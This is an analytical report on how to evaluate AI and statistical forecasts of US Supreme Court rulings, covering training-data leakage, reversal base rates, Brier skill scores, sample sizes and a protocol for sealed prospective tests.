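Llama 3.1 can't have learned the OT2024 rulings in pretraining, because Meta released it more than two months before the term began. The models that extracted the features might have learned them. Stiglitz calls these models "frontier LLMs" without naming them. He wrote publicly about the project in September 2025, after the Court had decided all the OT2024 cases, and by then some models had trained on text from 2025.

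An extracting model could leak the result without stating it. If its training data included the ruling that upheld the TikTok law, for example, its description of what was at stake might emphasize national security more, and free speech less, than it would have before the ruling. Llama could then pick up the slant. It could also have learned to use such slants during training, because most of the training cases were years old and the extracting models' data probably covered those results too. If that data covered the older results but not the OT2024 ones, the leak could instead lower Llama's accuracy, because Llama would have learned to rely on a slant that was missing from the test cases.

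Two results suggest that any leak through the documents was small. The version without argument did no better than the always-reverse rule, which would be odd if the summaries of the briefs hinted at the winner. The full model also got the TikTok case wrong, although the ruling was among the most heavily reported of the term. Neither result rules out a leak through the argument features. Hindsight could have affected judgments about whether a question was hostile, though not counts of questions. Stiglitz could check this by repeating the extraction with a model released before October 2024.

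The second possible route is through the researcher. Stiglitz kept OT2024 out of the training data, but he also had to choose among versions of the model. He tried a standard method for correcting the probabilities but did not use it. He gave the version without argument one fewer pass through the training data because it tended to overfit, meaning it learned quirks of the training cases. He also corrected the malformed data and noted how much accuracy improved.

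Each of these choices depends on results from some set of cases. When he explains how he linked the votes, he mentions validation data, which researchers set aside for such decisions. But he doesn't say which terms it came from or whether he used it for the other choices. If he compared versions on OT2024, the 82% is partly due to picking the version that happened to suit that term. With 56 cases, getting two more right raises the score by almost four percentage points.

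Forecasts made before the decisions avoid both problems, and Stiglitz has posted such forecasts for October Term 2025 on his research log. His article does not score them. It appeared on 27 April 2026, when the Court had not yet ruled in more than half of the argued cases. The forecasts will be better evidence than the 82%, provided he counts every case and scores the forecasts as first posted.

### Prompting models without extra training

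Fine-tuning needs thousands of past votes. A simpler approach is to give a general-purpose model the case and ask for a prediction. According to Stiglitz, Haim and colleagues did this for October Term 2023 with several models, which predicted between 76% and 82% of cases correctly. The best model came close to the FantasySCOTUS crowd's 83% that term and to the fine-tuned model's score the following term. With 55 to 60 cases in a term, the best and worst models differed by only three or four cases.

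These scores depend heavily on when each model's training ended. The Court issued the OT2023 decisions between late 2023 and 1 July 2024.

| Training cutoff | Example | OT2023 rulings the model could have read |
|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | The original GPT-4 | None |
| December 2023 | Llama 3.1 | The first few |
| June or July 2024 | GPT-OSS-120B | Most or all |
| September 2024 | GPT-5.1 | All |

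The examples are illustrative, since Stiglitz identifies the models in the study only as "various foundation models". Most leading models on the market in 2026 would fail the check. A score of about 80% doesn't show that a model passed, because weakly memorizing some rulings might add only a few correct predictions.

### Expecting the justices to divide

Stillwell and Harrington's choice of models and cases makes this check much easier. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI released the four models between the spring and the end of September 2025, and the term opened on 6 October, according to Good Judgment Open's *2025-26 Supreme Court "SCOTUSbot" Forecasting Challenge*. The original models therefore cannot have been trained on the term's rulings, even if a researcher ran the test after the last ruling. The outcomes could still have reached the models through web searches or through case descriptions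 taken from documents written after the decisions. The Court issued its final opinions in argued cases on 30 June 2026, according to David Lat's *Supreme Court Term In Review*, and the study is dated ten days later.

Stillwell and Harrington found that the models predicted some aspects of the decisions surprisingly well, but that the usual measures exaggerated their ability. Much of their accuracy on individual votes came from patterns in how the justices usually divide, which a model can use without understanding the case.

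A hypothetical term of 60 cases shows how well a forecaster can score using that knowledge. The six conservative justices outvote the three liberals in 20 cases, and the Court is unanimous in the other 40. The forecaster predicts a 6–3 ideological split every time and always guesses correctly which way the conservatives will vote. It gets all nine votes right in each divided case and six of nine in each unanimous one. It therefore predicts every winner and 420 of 540 votes (78%) correctly, even though it wrongly predicts a split in two-thirds of the cases.

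The real models made this mistake most often in politically charged cases decided on narrow grounds. Stiglitz's model had a similar weakness a year earlier. In unanimous cases it picked the winner 87% of the time but got only 75% of the votes right, so it must have predicted dissents that never happened. A technical ground can unite the Court, as it did in *Bouarfa*. The justices might well have divided over immigration policy, but they all agreed that the law barred courts from reviewing the decision at issue.

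The October 2025 term also had ideological splits. The podcast publisher CAFE notes that several important rulings divided the justices six to three, but it rejects the idea that this happens in every big case. In *Trump v. Barbara*, on the president's attempt to restrict birthright citizenship, justices from both blocs supported the judgment against the administration, according to Feldman. A forecaster who assumed that the conservatives would vote together for the president would have been wrong about both how the justices divided and who won.

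SCOTUSbot did better in that case. The tool builds a separate model of each justice from the justice's votes, speeches and writings. On 28 May 2026 The Economist published SCOTUSbot's forecast that the president would lose *Barbara* 8–1. The administration did lose, as many observers had expected. Feldman cites a Washington Post analysis from before the argument that rated the administration's chances as extremely low, so the result is only weak evidence that SCOTUSbot forecasts better than an ordinary newspaper reader. Good Judgment Open allows a closer comparison, because it invited the public to compete with the language models in forecasting several of the term's major cases.

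### Three forecasts of *Chatrie*

The *Chatrie* test is small enough to describe in full. Police investigating a bank robbery had used a geofence warrant, which orders a company to identify the devices in a certain area at a certain time. Google first gave them anonymous location records for devices within 150 metres of the bank and within half an hour of the robbery. The warrant then let the police ask for further records and names without going back to a judge. One of the three accounts they identified belonged to Okello Chatrie.

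The Fourth Circuit upheld the use of this evidence by a vote of 14 to 1, but the judges disagreed about why. Seven thought obtaining the records was not a search under the Fourth Amendment, and seven thought it was. Several relied on the good-faith exception, which lets prosecutors use evidence from a defective warrant if the police reasonably trusted it.

After the Supreme Court heard argument, the testers gave CoCounsel, Harvey and Lexis Protégé the same material: the petition, both sides' main briefs, one volume of the case record and the argument transcript. They ran the same long prompt once in each product. The National Law Review published the predictions on 17 June 2026, without saying which product had made each one.

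| | Predicted result | Predicted dissenters |
|---|---|---|
| Platform 1 | Reverse, 5–4 | Thomas, Alito, Kavanaugh, Barrett |
| Platform 2 | Reverse, 5–4 | Thomas, Alito, Kavanaugh, Barrett |
| Platform 3 | Reverse, 7–2 | Thomas, Alito |

All three platforms expected a majority to object to how the police got the records, mainly because no judge had supervised the later steps. The Court ruled 6–3 that the government had carried out a search, so the platforms were right about the direction of the ruling, although the Associated Press's report of the argument had pointed the other way. None predicted the exact vote, as two expected five votes for Chatrie's side and one expected seven.

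The vote on the search also isn't quite enough to determine whether the Court affirmed or reversed, which was the question in the prompt. Under the good-faith exception, the Court could have found the search unlawful and still let the conviction stand. An evaluator scoring "reverse" needs to know how the Court disposed of the Fourth Circuit's judgment as well as how it ruled on the Fourth Amendment.

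One correct result is weak evidence of skill, as the testers stressed. A platform might be as good as Stiglitz's model, which was right 82% of the time, or it might simply predict reversal in every case, which was right 73% of the time in OT2024. If these two possibilities start out equally likely, one correct forecast raises the chance that the platform is as good as the model from 50% to 53%. Three platforms that agree don't provide three times as much evidence, because they use the same documents and may run on similar models.

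The prompt required confidence ratings of high, medium or low instead of probabilities, so the answers can't be given a Brier score. It also put the votes before the majority opinion, so the opinion is poor evidence of how a platform arrived at its predicted votes. Each platform answered only once, so it is unclear whether Platform 3 would consistently differ from the other platforms on Justices Kavanaugh and Barrett or would have agreed with them on a second try.

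The test's best feature is that it was published before the ruling. The testers told the products to ignore outside information but couldn't be sure that they did. Any outside information the products used could have included other people's predictions, but not the ruling itself.

### Newer models and the next term

The models in these tests are now old. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have released much stronger ones since Stillwell and Harrington chose theirs, and Llama 3.1 dates from 2024. Current models may well forecast the Court better than these did.

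Forecasting results on other subjects also went out of date during 2026. *AI forecasting in 2026* reported that professional forecasters were still beating individual bots in May, and that most claims that bots had matched them rested on backtests whose results live tests had not reliably reproduced. In Metaculus's comparison for May to August, a team of the ten best bots statistically tied with a team of ten professionals. The questions covered many subjects, so the tie doesn't show that bots match the best forecasters of the Supreme Court.

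Models released in November 2026 may have trained on the rulings from October Term 2025, so a fair test of them has to use decisions from October Term 2026. The Supreme Court usually issues most of a term's decisions after the new year, so an evaluator who records forecasts this winter can still cover most of the term.

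## How much of the accuracy comes from base rates

Stiglitz's model correctly predicted 82% of the Supreme Court's cases in a term when always predicting reversal would have been right in 73%. The 73% is a base rate, meaning how often an outcome occurs across a class of cases, and a forecaster can match it without reading the briefs. Base rates differ so much between courts that an accuracy figure means little unless the reader knows which court it comes from.

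### Why the Supreme Court reverses and appeals courts affirm

| Court and period | Share of decisions that reversed |
|---|---|
| US Supreme Court, 2007 to February 2026 | 71% |
| Texas Supreme Court, 2025–26 term | 75.8% |
| Federal appeals courts, year to September 2025 | 7.9% |
| Private civil appeals only, excluding prisoners' cases | 11.5% |
| Criminal appeals only | 7.5% |
| Appeals from government agencies only | 6.2% |

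The US Supreme Court figure comes from Ballotpedia, the Texas figure from Gibson Dunn's *Texas Supreme Court Statistics*, and the rest from U.S. Courts, whose table leaves out the Federal Circuit.

Most people who lose in a federal trial court can appeal without asking permission, and a convicted defendant facing years in prison has good reason to appeal even when the chance of winning is small. As a result, the appeals courts get many weak cases. They also defer to trial judges on questions of fact.

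The Supreme Court chooses nearly all its cases. It grants about 4.1% of paid petitions, those whose filers pay the Court's fee, according to Supreme Court Report, a site that tracks the docket. Because it takes so few, the justices have little reason to hear a case they think was decided correctly. The Court can therefore reverse in most of the cases it hears even if it disagrees with few of the rulings brought to it. In an invented example with the same grant rate, the Court receives 1,000 petitions and would reverse in 100 of them if it heard them all. It grants 30 of those 100 and 11 of the other 900, so it reverses in 30 of the 41 cases it hears, or 73%.

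The Texas court also picks most of its cases from petitions and reverses about as often as the Supreme Court, although its judges and law are different. Case selection is therefore a likelier explanation for the reversal rate than anything peculiar to the nine justices. But the justices also take cases because lower courts disagree or the issue is important, and in those cases they may well affirm, as they did in *V.O.S. Selections*.

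For the appeals courts' 7.9% reversal rate, U.S. Courts counts partial reversals as affirmances and includes dismissals in the total. Among appeals that ended in either an affirmance or a reversal, about 10% were reversals, so a model that always predicted "affirm" would be right about 90% of the time. A legal AI product that advertised 90% accuracy on federal appeals might therefore have no forecasting skill.

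One unusual court can also move the national figure. The D.C. Circuit reversed in 153 of its 176 criminal appeals that year, probably because it threw out convictions after the president pardoned the January 6 defendants. Without those appeals, the national reversal rate in criminal cases would have been 5.4% instead of 7.5%.

The Supreme Court's reversal rate depends on which cases an evaluator counts. For October Term 2024, Stiglitz counts 41 reversals in 56 cases (73%). Ballotpedia's *SCOTUS case reversal rates (2007 Present)* lists 47 reversals and 16 affirmances (75%). In *Final Stat Pack for the 2024-25 term*, Truscott and Feldman (2025) count 44 reversals in 59 cases from the federal appeals courts (75%). Those totals include *Trump v. CASA* three times, once for each circuit it came from.

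Summary reversals, in which the Court overturns a ruling without full briefing or argument, can widen these differences. Vladeck's *The Term of the Summary Reversal* reports eight in October Term 2025 by June, compared with two the term before and none in October Term 2023. Adding eight to a term with 41 reversals in 56 argued cases would raise the reversal rate from 73% to 77%. Summary reversals don't belong in a test of forecasts made at oral argument, because those cases aren't argued.

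The rate for argued cases can change too. The justices faulted circuit judges' rulings less often in October Term 2025 than in other recent terms, according to Law360's *After Tense Terms, Hints Of High Court Harmony With Circuits*. Attorneys told Law360 that the lower courts were probably adjusting to the conservative majority. If so, a rule that worked in 2024 will gradually stop working as lower-court judges learn what the justices want.

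### Disputes that never reach a judge

Selection starts before anyone petitions a court. In 1984 George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued that lopsided disputes tend to settle, because the side that expects to lose can avoid the cost of litigation by paying the other side. The disputes that go to judgment should be the close ones, and each side should win about half of them whatever the legal standard. As Stiglitz explains, this holds only if both sides can predict the result fairly well and have about the same amount at stake. Criminal appeals don't meet the second condition, which is one reason their reversal rate is so far from 50%.

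Win rates are a poor test of Priest and Klein's theory. If half of all litigants were certain to win and half were certain to lose, the win rate would be 50%, but none of the cases would be close. Stiglitz therefore uses his model's probabilities of reversal. For October Term 2024, they average about 65%, and very few are near zero or 100%. He takes this as support for the theory and attributes the tilt towards reversal to the justices choosing their cases.

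A forecaster who can't tell the cases apart will also give nearly all of them a probability near the base rate, so the bunching could mean that the cases were close, or only that the model had little information about them.

### October Term 2024 case by case

A rule that always predicts reversal was right in 41 of Stiglitz's 56 cases, and his model was right in 46. The FantasySCOTUS crowd was right in 42 of the 55 cases the league scored. Scaled to 55 cases, the rule's total is about 40 and the model's about 45. A rerun of the Katz team's random forest, restricted to facts known at argument, did no better than the rule.

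The model and the rule disagreed only in the nine cases where the model predicted an affirmance. The model was right in seven and the rule in two. If each were equally likely to be right when they disagreed, a split at least that uneven would happen about 18% of the time, so the term's results are weak evidence that the model would be more accurate than the rule in the long run.

Seven affirmances in nine cases is much better evidence that the model could tell some cases apart. The Court affirmed in 15 of the 56 cases, so nine cases picked at random would include two or three affirmances on average, and seven or more less than once in a thousand tries. The number of correct answers leaves out most of this information, because a forecaster gets no credit for giving a 45% chance of affirmance to a case that is later affirmed when it gives other cases 20%.

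The model's advantage also varied by subject. Stiglitz's precision and recall figures imply that it predicted reversal in all 16 cases about economic activity and was right in 12. It got six of the ten criminal procedure cases right, and the Court reversed in six. In these 26 cases, nearly half the total, the model therefore scored the same as the always-reverse rule. Its whole lead came from other subjects, including judicial power, where it got two more of the 12 cases right than the rule would have.

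This matters because Stiglitz uses accuracy to compare how well the law in different areas guides the public. He cautions that the samples are small. But an accuracy of 75% in economic cases shows only how often the Court reversed in them, not whether the law was clear.

The same adjustment changes the picture for individual justices.

| Justice | Model's accuracy | Always predicting a vote to reverse | Difference in points |
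|---|---|---|---|
| Sotomayor | 86% | about 69% | 17 |
| Gorsuch | 70% | 55% | 15 |
| Jackson | 86% | about 72% | 14 |
| Alito | 67% | 56% | 11 |
| Thomas | 70% | 59% | 11 |
| Kagan | 71% | about 65% | 6 |
| Barrett | 70% | 66% | 4 |
| Roberts | 77% | about 74% | 3 |
| Kavanaugh | 74% | about 74% | 0 |

The third column follows from the precision and recall that Stiglitz reports for each justice. The model was much more accurate for Chief Justice Roberts than for Justice Alito, but Roberts voted to reverse so often that the model improved on the simple rule by only one or two votes for him, compared with six for Alito. Differences of a few votes could easily be luck, so the order of the justices in the table isn't reliable.

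### Scoring probabilities against a constant forecast

Stiglitz compares his model's Brier score for votes, 0.17, with 0.35 for a baseline that is certain of reversal every time. The model's score is half as large, which looks impressive. But nobody who knew that about a third of votes are to affirm would claim to be certain. A fairer baseline gives every vote the same probability, equal to the base rate. If the event happens in a share *b* of cases, that forecast has a Brier score of

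*b*(1 − *b*)

The justices cast 328 of 501 votes to reverse, so *b* is 0.655 and the constant forecast scores 0.226. The skill score is the proportion by which a forecaster improves on a baseline:

Skill score = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score / baseline's Brier score)

A forecaster with a skill score of zero does no better than the baseline, and one with a skill score of 1 is perfect.

| | Votes | Cases |
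|---|---|---|
| Stiglitz's model | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Certain of reversal | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| Constant forecast at the term's own rate | 0.226 | 0.196 |
| Skill score against certainty | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| Skill score against the constant forecast | 0.25 | 0.18 |

The fairer baseline cuts the model's apparent skill by about half. An improvement of 18% to 25% over the base rate is still progress for a court whose cases are hard to predict. Stiglitz published his Brier scores to only two decimal places, so the improvement for cases could be from about 16% to 21%.

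Brier scores depend on how predictable the questions are, so Stiglitz's claim that 0.17 is close to the benchmarks for human superforecasters rests on an invalid comparison. A forecaster who knew nothing about the cases and gave every ordinary federal appeal a 10% chance of reversal would score about 0.09, far better than 0.17. The two untrained Qwen models that Zhang and Stadie tested on 90 recent federal appeals scored 0.293 and 0.353. If those appeals were typical, both models would have scored much better by predicting the base rate for every case.

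### Baselines that borrow from the answers

The constant forecasts in the table have an unfair advantage of their own. Nobody knew in October 2024 that the justices would cast 65.5% of their votes that term to reverse. An honest baseline has to use earlier terms. Taking October Term 2024 out of Ballotpedia's count leaves the long-run rate at about 71%. If a forecaster says *q* every time and the true rate turns out to be *b*, the Brier score is

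*b*(1 − *b*) + (*q* − *b*)²

With *q* at 0.71, the score for cases rises from 0.196 to 0.197, so hindsight hardly mattered here. It would matter more in a term when the reversal rate changed. If the Court reversed in only 60% of cases, a forecaster who still forecast 73% would score 0.257, compared with 0.240 for forecasting 60%.

Hindsight inflates a baseline's apparent accuracy far more when the baseline has many numbers to fit. Truscott and Feldman's table shows that the Court reversed the Fourth Circuit in all eight of its cases, the Tenth in all five, the Fifth in ten of 13 and the Sixth in two of four. A forecaster who gave each case its own circuit's reversal rate for that term would have had a Brier score of 0.150 over the 59 cases, apparently better than Stiglitz's model, using no information about each case except the court below.

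No one could have made those forecasts before the term, because nobody knew then that the Fourth Circuit would lose all eight of its cases, and there is no reason to expect that to happen again. The baseline fits 13 rates to 59 results, and some circuits had only two cases. An evaluator who used it would wrongly conclude that the model had no skill. A researcher could also make the opposite mistake by trying several baselines and reporting the one that makes the model look best. Evaluators can avoid both mistakes by choosing the baseline from earlier terms, before they see any of the new results.

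### How many cases it takes to see a difference

Suppose a model really does predict 80% of cases correctly, and an evaluator wants to show that it beats a fixed 73%. The usual standard is a test at 5% significance with 80% power. This means that a model with no advantage would appear to differ from 73% only 5% of the time, and that the test would detect a true 80% model four times out of five. The number of cases needed is

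*n* = [1.96 × √(0.73 × 0.27) + 0.84 × √(0.80 × 0.20)]² / (0.80 − 0.73)² ≈ 297

The 1.96 comes from the 5% and the 0.84 from the 80%. At 56 cases a term, 297 cases would take more than five terms, and by then the Court's membership might have changed and developers would have retired the model. In a single term, the same test would detect the model's advantage less than one time in five.

An evaluator can do somewhat better by looking only at cases where the model and the rule disagree. If Stiglitz's model continued to disagree with the rule in nine of every 56 cases and to be right in seven of those nine, about 140 cases would be enough. That would still take two or three terms, and the estimate assumes that the model's lead in October Term 2024 wasn't partly luck.

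Counting the justices' 501 votes does less to solve the problem than it seems to, because the votes are closely linked. Alito and Thomas agreed in 97% of cases that term, and Jackson and Sotomayor in 94%, according to Truscott and Feldman. Stiglitz's breakdown by vote margin implies that two justices picked at random disagreed in about 26% of cases. If the votes had been independent, with the same overall share to reverse, the two would have disagreed in about 45%. The correlation between two justices' votes in a case is therefore about 1 − 26/45, or 0.43.

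A standard correction for grouped data divides the number of votes by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of votes in each case and *r* is the correlation. With nine justices and a correlation of 0.43, the divisor is about 4.4, so the 501 votes give about as much information as 113 independent votes for estimating how often justices reverse.

The same correction shows roughly how secure the model's lead on votes is. The model got 74% of votes right and the always-reverse rule got 65%. That gap would be more than four times the typical chance error if all 501 votes were independent, but it is only about twice that error with the corrected count of 113. The true figure depends on how much the model's mistakes cluster within cases, which may differ from how much the justices' votes do.

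### Guessing votes from ideology

Predicting reversal helps most when forecasting the outcomes of cases. When forecasting justices' votes, a forecaster can also use the Court's usual split between six conservatives and three liberals. That split accounted for much of the vote accuracy that Stillwell and Harrington measured in October Term 2025.

Ideology is of little use without some information about the case. The crudest ideological baseline predicts that the six conservatives will vote to reverse and the three liberals to affirm in every case. In October Term 2024, this rule would have got about 53% of votes right, well below the 65% for always predicting reversal, because the liberals also voted to reverse most of the time. Both rules would have got 41 of 56 cases right, since both predict that the Court will reverse every time, so case accuracy doesn't reflect the ideological rule's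 errors on the liberals' votes.

One baseline gives each justice a constant probability based on how often that justice votes to reverse. Even with rates taken from the test term itself, this only lowers the Brier score for votes from 0.226 to 0.222. A justice's ideology becomes useful once the forecaster knows which side the conservatives are likely to favour. Forecasters can often guess this from whether the lower court's ruling was liberal or conservative, and the 2002 classification trees relied heavily on that information.

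An evaluator can therefore use two baselines, one with no facts about the case and one with only the lower court's direction. If a language model beats the first but not the second, its legal analysis probably added nothing to a guess about which side each bloc prefers. Feldman compared ideology scores alone, measures of oral argument, and a combination of the two on the 495 votes in the 56 signed decisions of October Term 2025. Such a comparison can show what oral argument adds to ideology scores.

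How much ideology helps a forecaster depends on the term. The liberal justices dissented together from a 6–3 decision in 9% of cases in October Term 2024, according to Truscott and Feldman. An average of nearly 14% of decisions split along ideological lines from 2020 to 2024, according to KION's *It's a 6-3 Supreme Court* (2026). A forecaster who always expected the blocs to divide would therefore have scored worse in October Term 2024 than in a typical recent term, even with the same understanding of the law.

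Models can also rely on ideology too much. Next Big Idea Club's *Forget Left vs. Right. Here's What Really Drives the Supreme Court* describes a test that gave a popular AI model the briefs from each case in October Term 2024. The model predicted unanimous decisions in 21% of cases and 6–3 splits in 42%, while the actual figures were 42% and 15%. The Court's average rate of unanimity since 2005 is 44.5%, so a forecaster who used that average without reading any briefs would have been much closer to the actual rate.

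### Why macro-F1 does not settle the question

Stiglitz also reports a macro-F1 of 0.72 for votes and 0.73 for cases, compared with 0.40 and 0.42 for the always-reverse rule. The gap is large partly because the rule scores zero on affirmances, no matter how often it is right overall.

Random guessing beats the always-reverse rule on macro-F1. If a forecaster predicts reversal for a randomly chosen 65.5% of votes, the expected F1 is about 0.655 for reversals and 0.345 for affirmances, so the macro-F1 is about 0.50. But only about 55% of the guesses are right, ten percentage points fewer than with the always-reverse rule. An evaluator who chose between the two by macro-F1 would therefore pick the less accurate one.

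The version of Stiglitz's model without oral argument shows the same thing with real forecasts. Its macro-F1 for cases was 0.55, compared with 0.42 for the rule, although it got one fewer case right. Macro-F1 also ignores how confident the forecasts were. It is useful for checking whether a model ever identifies affirmances, but a skill score against the base rate better measures whether the model's probabilities improve on a simple guess.

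### When a base rate is the right forecast

Relying on a base rate is a legitimate way to forecast. A lawyer defending a favourable ruling in the Supreme Court should tell the client that the Court overturns about seven in ten such rulings, and should have strong reasons before giving better odds. Stiglitz's model does what a sensible forecaster would do when it predicts reversal in cases that provide little other useful information.

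The base rate also affects how far new evidence should move a forecast. Suppose the judges harshly question the party challenging the ruling, and this is twice as likely when they go on to affirm as when they go on to reverse. In the Supreme Court, the chance of reversal should fall from 71% to 55%, so reversal is still more likely than not. In a federal appeals court with a 10% base rate, it should fall from 10% to about 5%.

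Readers can mistake a prediction based only on the base rate for legal analysis. A rule that always predicts reversal would have been wrong about *V.O.S. Selections* and, if vacating a judgment counts as reversing it, right about *Learning Resources*. Neither result shows whether the forecaster understood the tariff statute, which the Court read the same way in both cases.

Forecasts that depart from the base rate are the most informative to check. Stiglitz's model was right about seven of the nine affirmances it predicted when given the oral argument, but only three of the seven it predicted without it, which is not much better than picking cases at random.

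## Evaluation designs and the errors each one removes

Evaluators can use five main designs to test whether a forecaster can beat the base rate. The designs that rule out more leaks usually take longer and yield fewer cases.

| Design | What it rules out | What can still leak | Time | Supreme Court cases available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random split of old cases | Training on the test case itself | Other cases from the same and later terms, late-coded variables, post-decision text, a language model's memory | Hours | Thousands |
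| Later-term holdout | Training on cases from the test term or after it | Late-coded variables, post-decision text, a language model's memory | Hours | One term, or most of the Court's history with walk-forward testing |
| Backtest with masking or date filters | Some recall from names, some later web pages | The rest of the model's memory, misdated pages, search rankings | Days | About a thousand since OT2010 |
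| Decisions after the training cutoff | Memory of the outcome, if the cutoff is right | Web searches, post-decision case descriptions, choices the researcher made after seeing results | Days, once the Court has ruled | One or two terms, and fewer for newer models |
| Prospective test with sealed forecasts | Every route that starts from the published ruling | Inside information | Months | About 60 a term |

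### What each design costs

A random split is useful mainly for rejecting weak ideas. Kaufman and colleagues' database-only model did worse than always predicting that the petitioner would win, even on this easy test, which counts against the model more than a failure on later terms would have.

A later-term holdout keeps future information out of training only if the researcher also chooses the model's settings without looking at the test cases. In their study of American civil lawsuits, Lera and colleagues chose settings such as the depth of the decision trees by cross-validation within the earliest 80% of cases, and kept all the documents from each lawsuit in the same group.

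Splitting by date can still distort the mix of cases. The dataset could include a lawsuit filed in 2022 only if it had ended by the time the data was collected, so slow cases from the last few years may be missing. The test lawsuits average 7.0 documents and the training lawsuits 8.4, which fits this explanation, though a change in the kinds of lawsuits could also produce the difference. Longer cases were harder to predict, so a shortage of them would make the model look a little better than it is. Scoring a Supreme Court term in July instead of March avoids the same problem, because unanimous decisions are overrepresented among the early ones.

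Backtests with date filters offer far more cases, but the filters work badly. In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) sent queries about open prediction-market questions to four commercial search services every two days and stored the results. After the questions had settled, they reran the queries with date filters on. The new results came close to stating the outcome for up to 92% of the questions. Date filters also drop undated pages that a forecaster could have read at the time.

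A backtest can also reveal answers through its choice of questions. Suppose an evaluator in 2026 asks whether the Court will overrule a precedent by 2030, and includes the question because its answer is already known. The answer must be yes, since a "no" would not be known until 2030. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one forecasting data set, and at least 10% in another, had this flaw. Evaluators can avoid it by using only questions for which either answer could have been known by the time of the test.

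Testing on decisions made after the training cutoff is the quickest way to rule out memorised outcomes, but newer models leave fewer such decisions to test on. Li and colleagues point out that comparing several models requires questions later than all of their cutoffs. For example, two full terms of Supreme Court rulings came after Llama 3.1's cutoff, but an evaluator who wants to compare it with a model released in November 2026 can't safely use either term.

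A prospective test avoids all of this, but it requires waiting for the court to rule. It may not be possible to score a forecast made after an October argument until the following July, and by then the developer may have replaced the model.

### A protocol for one appeal

Suppose the Supreme Court has agreed to hear *Orrin Freight v. Department of Transportation*, an invented case in which an appeals court upheld a fine on a trucking company. The Court will hear argument on Tuesday 23 February 2027. A prospective test that includes this case could run as follows:

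1. *Register the cases.* In January, the evaluator publishes a list of every case due for argument from February onwards, and says what would remove a case from the list, such as a settlement before argument. If the Court has joined two appeals, each judgment gets its own entry.
2. *Freeze the model and the prompt.* The evaluator records the exact model version, the wording of the prompt, the order of the documents, the number of runs and the rule for combining them.
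3. *Freeze the documents.* The evaluator saves dated copies of the lower court's opinion and the parties' briefs.
4. *Forecast before argument.* On 22 February the model makes ten forecasts, which average a 66% chance of reversal.
5. *Forecast after argument.* On 24 February the evaluator adds the transcript and runs the same prompt ten more times. The average falls to 45%. The justices will probably vote that Friday, so both forecasts predate any inside knowledge of the result.
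6. *Seal both forecasts* on the day the model makes them.
7. *Score every case on the list* when the term ends, against baselines that the evaluator named in January.

The second step matters because small changes can have large effects. Kapoor and colleagues cite research in which reordering the examples in a prompt changed performance by ten percentage points or more. They also warn that a commercial model's behaviour can change over time. A downloaded open model will stay the same. An evaluator who uses a commercial model should state in the registration what will happen if the developer withdraws it partway through the test. The simplest rule is to keep the forecasts already made and treat the rest of the list as a separate test for the replacement.

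The main forecasts should run without web search. If the evaluator also tests a model that can search, that version needs its own entry and a log of every query, its time and the full text of its results. Tao and colleagues keep such a log, and when their program misses a collection date, they record a gap instead of reconstructing the results later. They also hide any result that shows the market price for the question, because the model could copy it. The search service has to stay the same throughout, because they found that switching services changed a model's Brier score by up to 0.043, more than the difference between the best and worst of the four models they tested.

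### Deciding in advance what counts as a reversal

The evaluator also has to write down how each possible ending will resolve. For the question "Will the Court reverse the judgment against Orrin Freight?", the rules might be these:

| What the Court does | Resolution |
|---|---|
| Affirms | No |
| Reverses or vacates the judgment | Yes |
| Affirms in part and reverses in part | Yes if the company no longer owes the full fine, otherwise no |
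| Divides evenly | No, because the judgment stands |
| Dismisses the case as improvidently granted | Void |
| Vacates the judgment because the dispute has ended | Void |
| Orders a second argument next term | Stays open |

Other rules would be reasonable too, as long as the evaluator fixes them before the rulings. The choice can change the results a good deal. Always predicting reversal was right in 75% of the October Term 2024 cases that Ballotpedia classifies as reversed or affirmed. Ballotpedia's count leaves out three dismissals and four opinions that fit neither label. If all seven counted as "not reversed", the same prediction would have been right in 67% of cases.

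An evaluator can avoid voiding cases by counting every unusual ending as "No", but this changes what the forecast means. Good Judgment Open's *In Case v. Montana, will the Supreme Court rule that police violated* (2025) asked about officers who entered a suicidal man's home without a warrant. The question would resolve as "No" if the Court sided with the police, decided the case without reaching the issue, or did not rule that term. The crowd's final forecast gave 68% to "No", which was the correct answer, but that figure combines the chance that the police would win with the chance that the Court would not decide the issue that term. Asking for separate probabilities of reversal, affirmance and any other ending is a better test of legal forecasting.

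### Sealing and scoring the forecasts

Sealing a forecast lets the evaluator prove when they made it without letting anyone else copy it. Evaluators usually do this with a hash, a short string of characters that a program computes from the forecast file. Changing a single digit in the file changes the hash completely, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct the file from the hash. The evaluator posts the hash on a website whose dates someone else controls, then publishes the file after the ruling. Anyone can then recompute the hash and check that it matches.

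The file needs a long random string as well as the forecast. There are only 101 whole percentages from 0 to 100, so without the random string a reader could compute the hash of each one and find the match. If copying isn't a concern, the evaluator can publish the forecast itself before the ruling, as the testers did in *Chatrie*.

If the Court affirms the fine in June, the forecast made before argument has a squared error of 0.44 and the one made after argument has a squared error of 0.20. A constant forecast of 71%, the long-run reversal rate, has a squared error of 0.50. The evaluator must add these to the scores for the other cases, whether or not the result is flattering, and report the two forecast dates separately. The other baselines should include the always-reverse rule, a forecast based only on whether the lower court's ruling was liberal or conservative, and a market price or crowd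 forecast from the same hour, if there is one.

### How a prospective test can still mislead

A timestamp shows when someone made a forecast, but not how many other forecasts they made. A dishonest forecaster could seal one file that predicts affirmance and another that predicts reversal, then open only the correct one. With five cases, 32 sealed files would cover every combination of results.

Selective publication has a similar effect even if every team is honest. Suppose 20 teams each test a model on 56 cases, each model has a true accuracy of 73%, and their errors are independent. The best of the 20 will score about 84% on average. If only that team publishes, readers will see a properly registered, prospective result that beats Stiglitz's 82%, from a model no better than the always-reverse rule. Real models make many of the same mistakes, so luck would add less than this, though still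 something. A public register helps if teams have to enter before the term and the register lists those that never report. SCOTUS Seer, a planned forecasting site, promises to timestamp and preserve every prediction, and has left its scorecard blank until it has real forecasts.

Repeated prompting can introduce error because a language model can give a different answer each time. If a model predicts reversal in 70% of its runs, the chance that ten runs include at least one predicted affirmance is 97%. A researcher who saves all ten and quotes one after the ruling can therefore nearly always find a correct forecast. A less obvious error occurs when the researcher chooses the most sensible-looking run before the ruling, because the test then partly measures the researcher's judgment. Averaging a fixed number of runs solves both problems.

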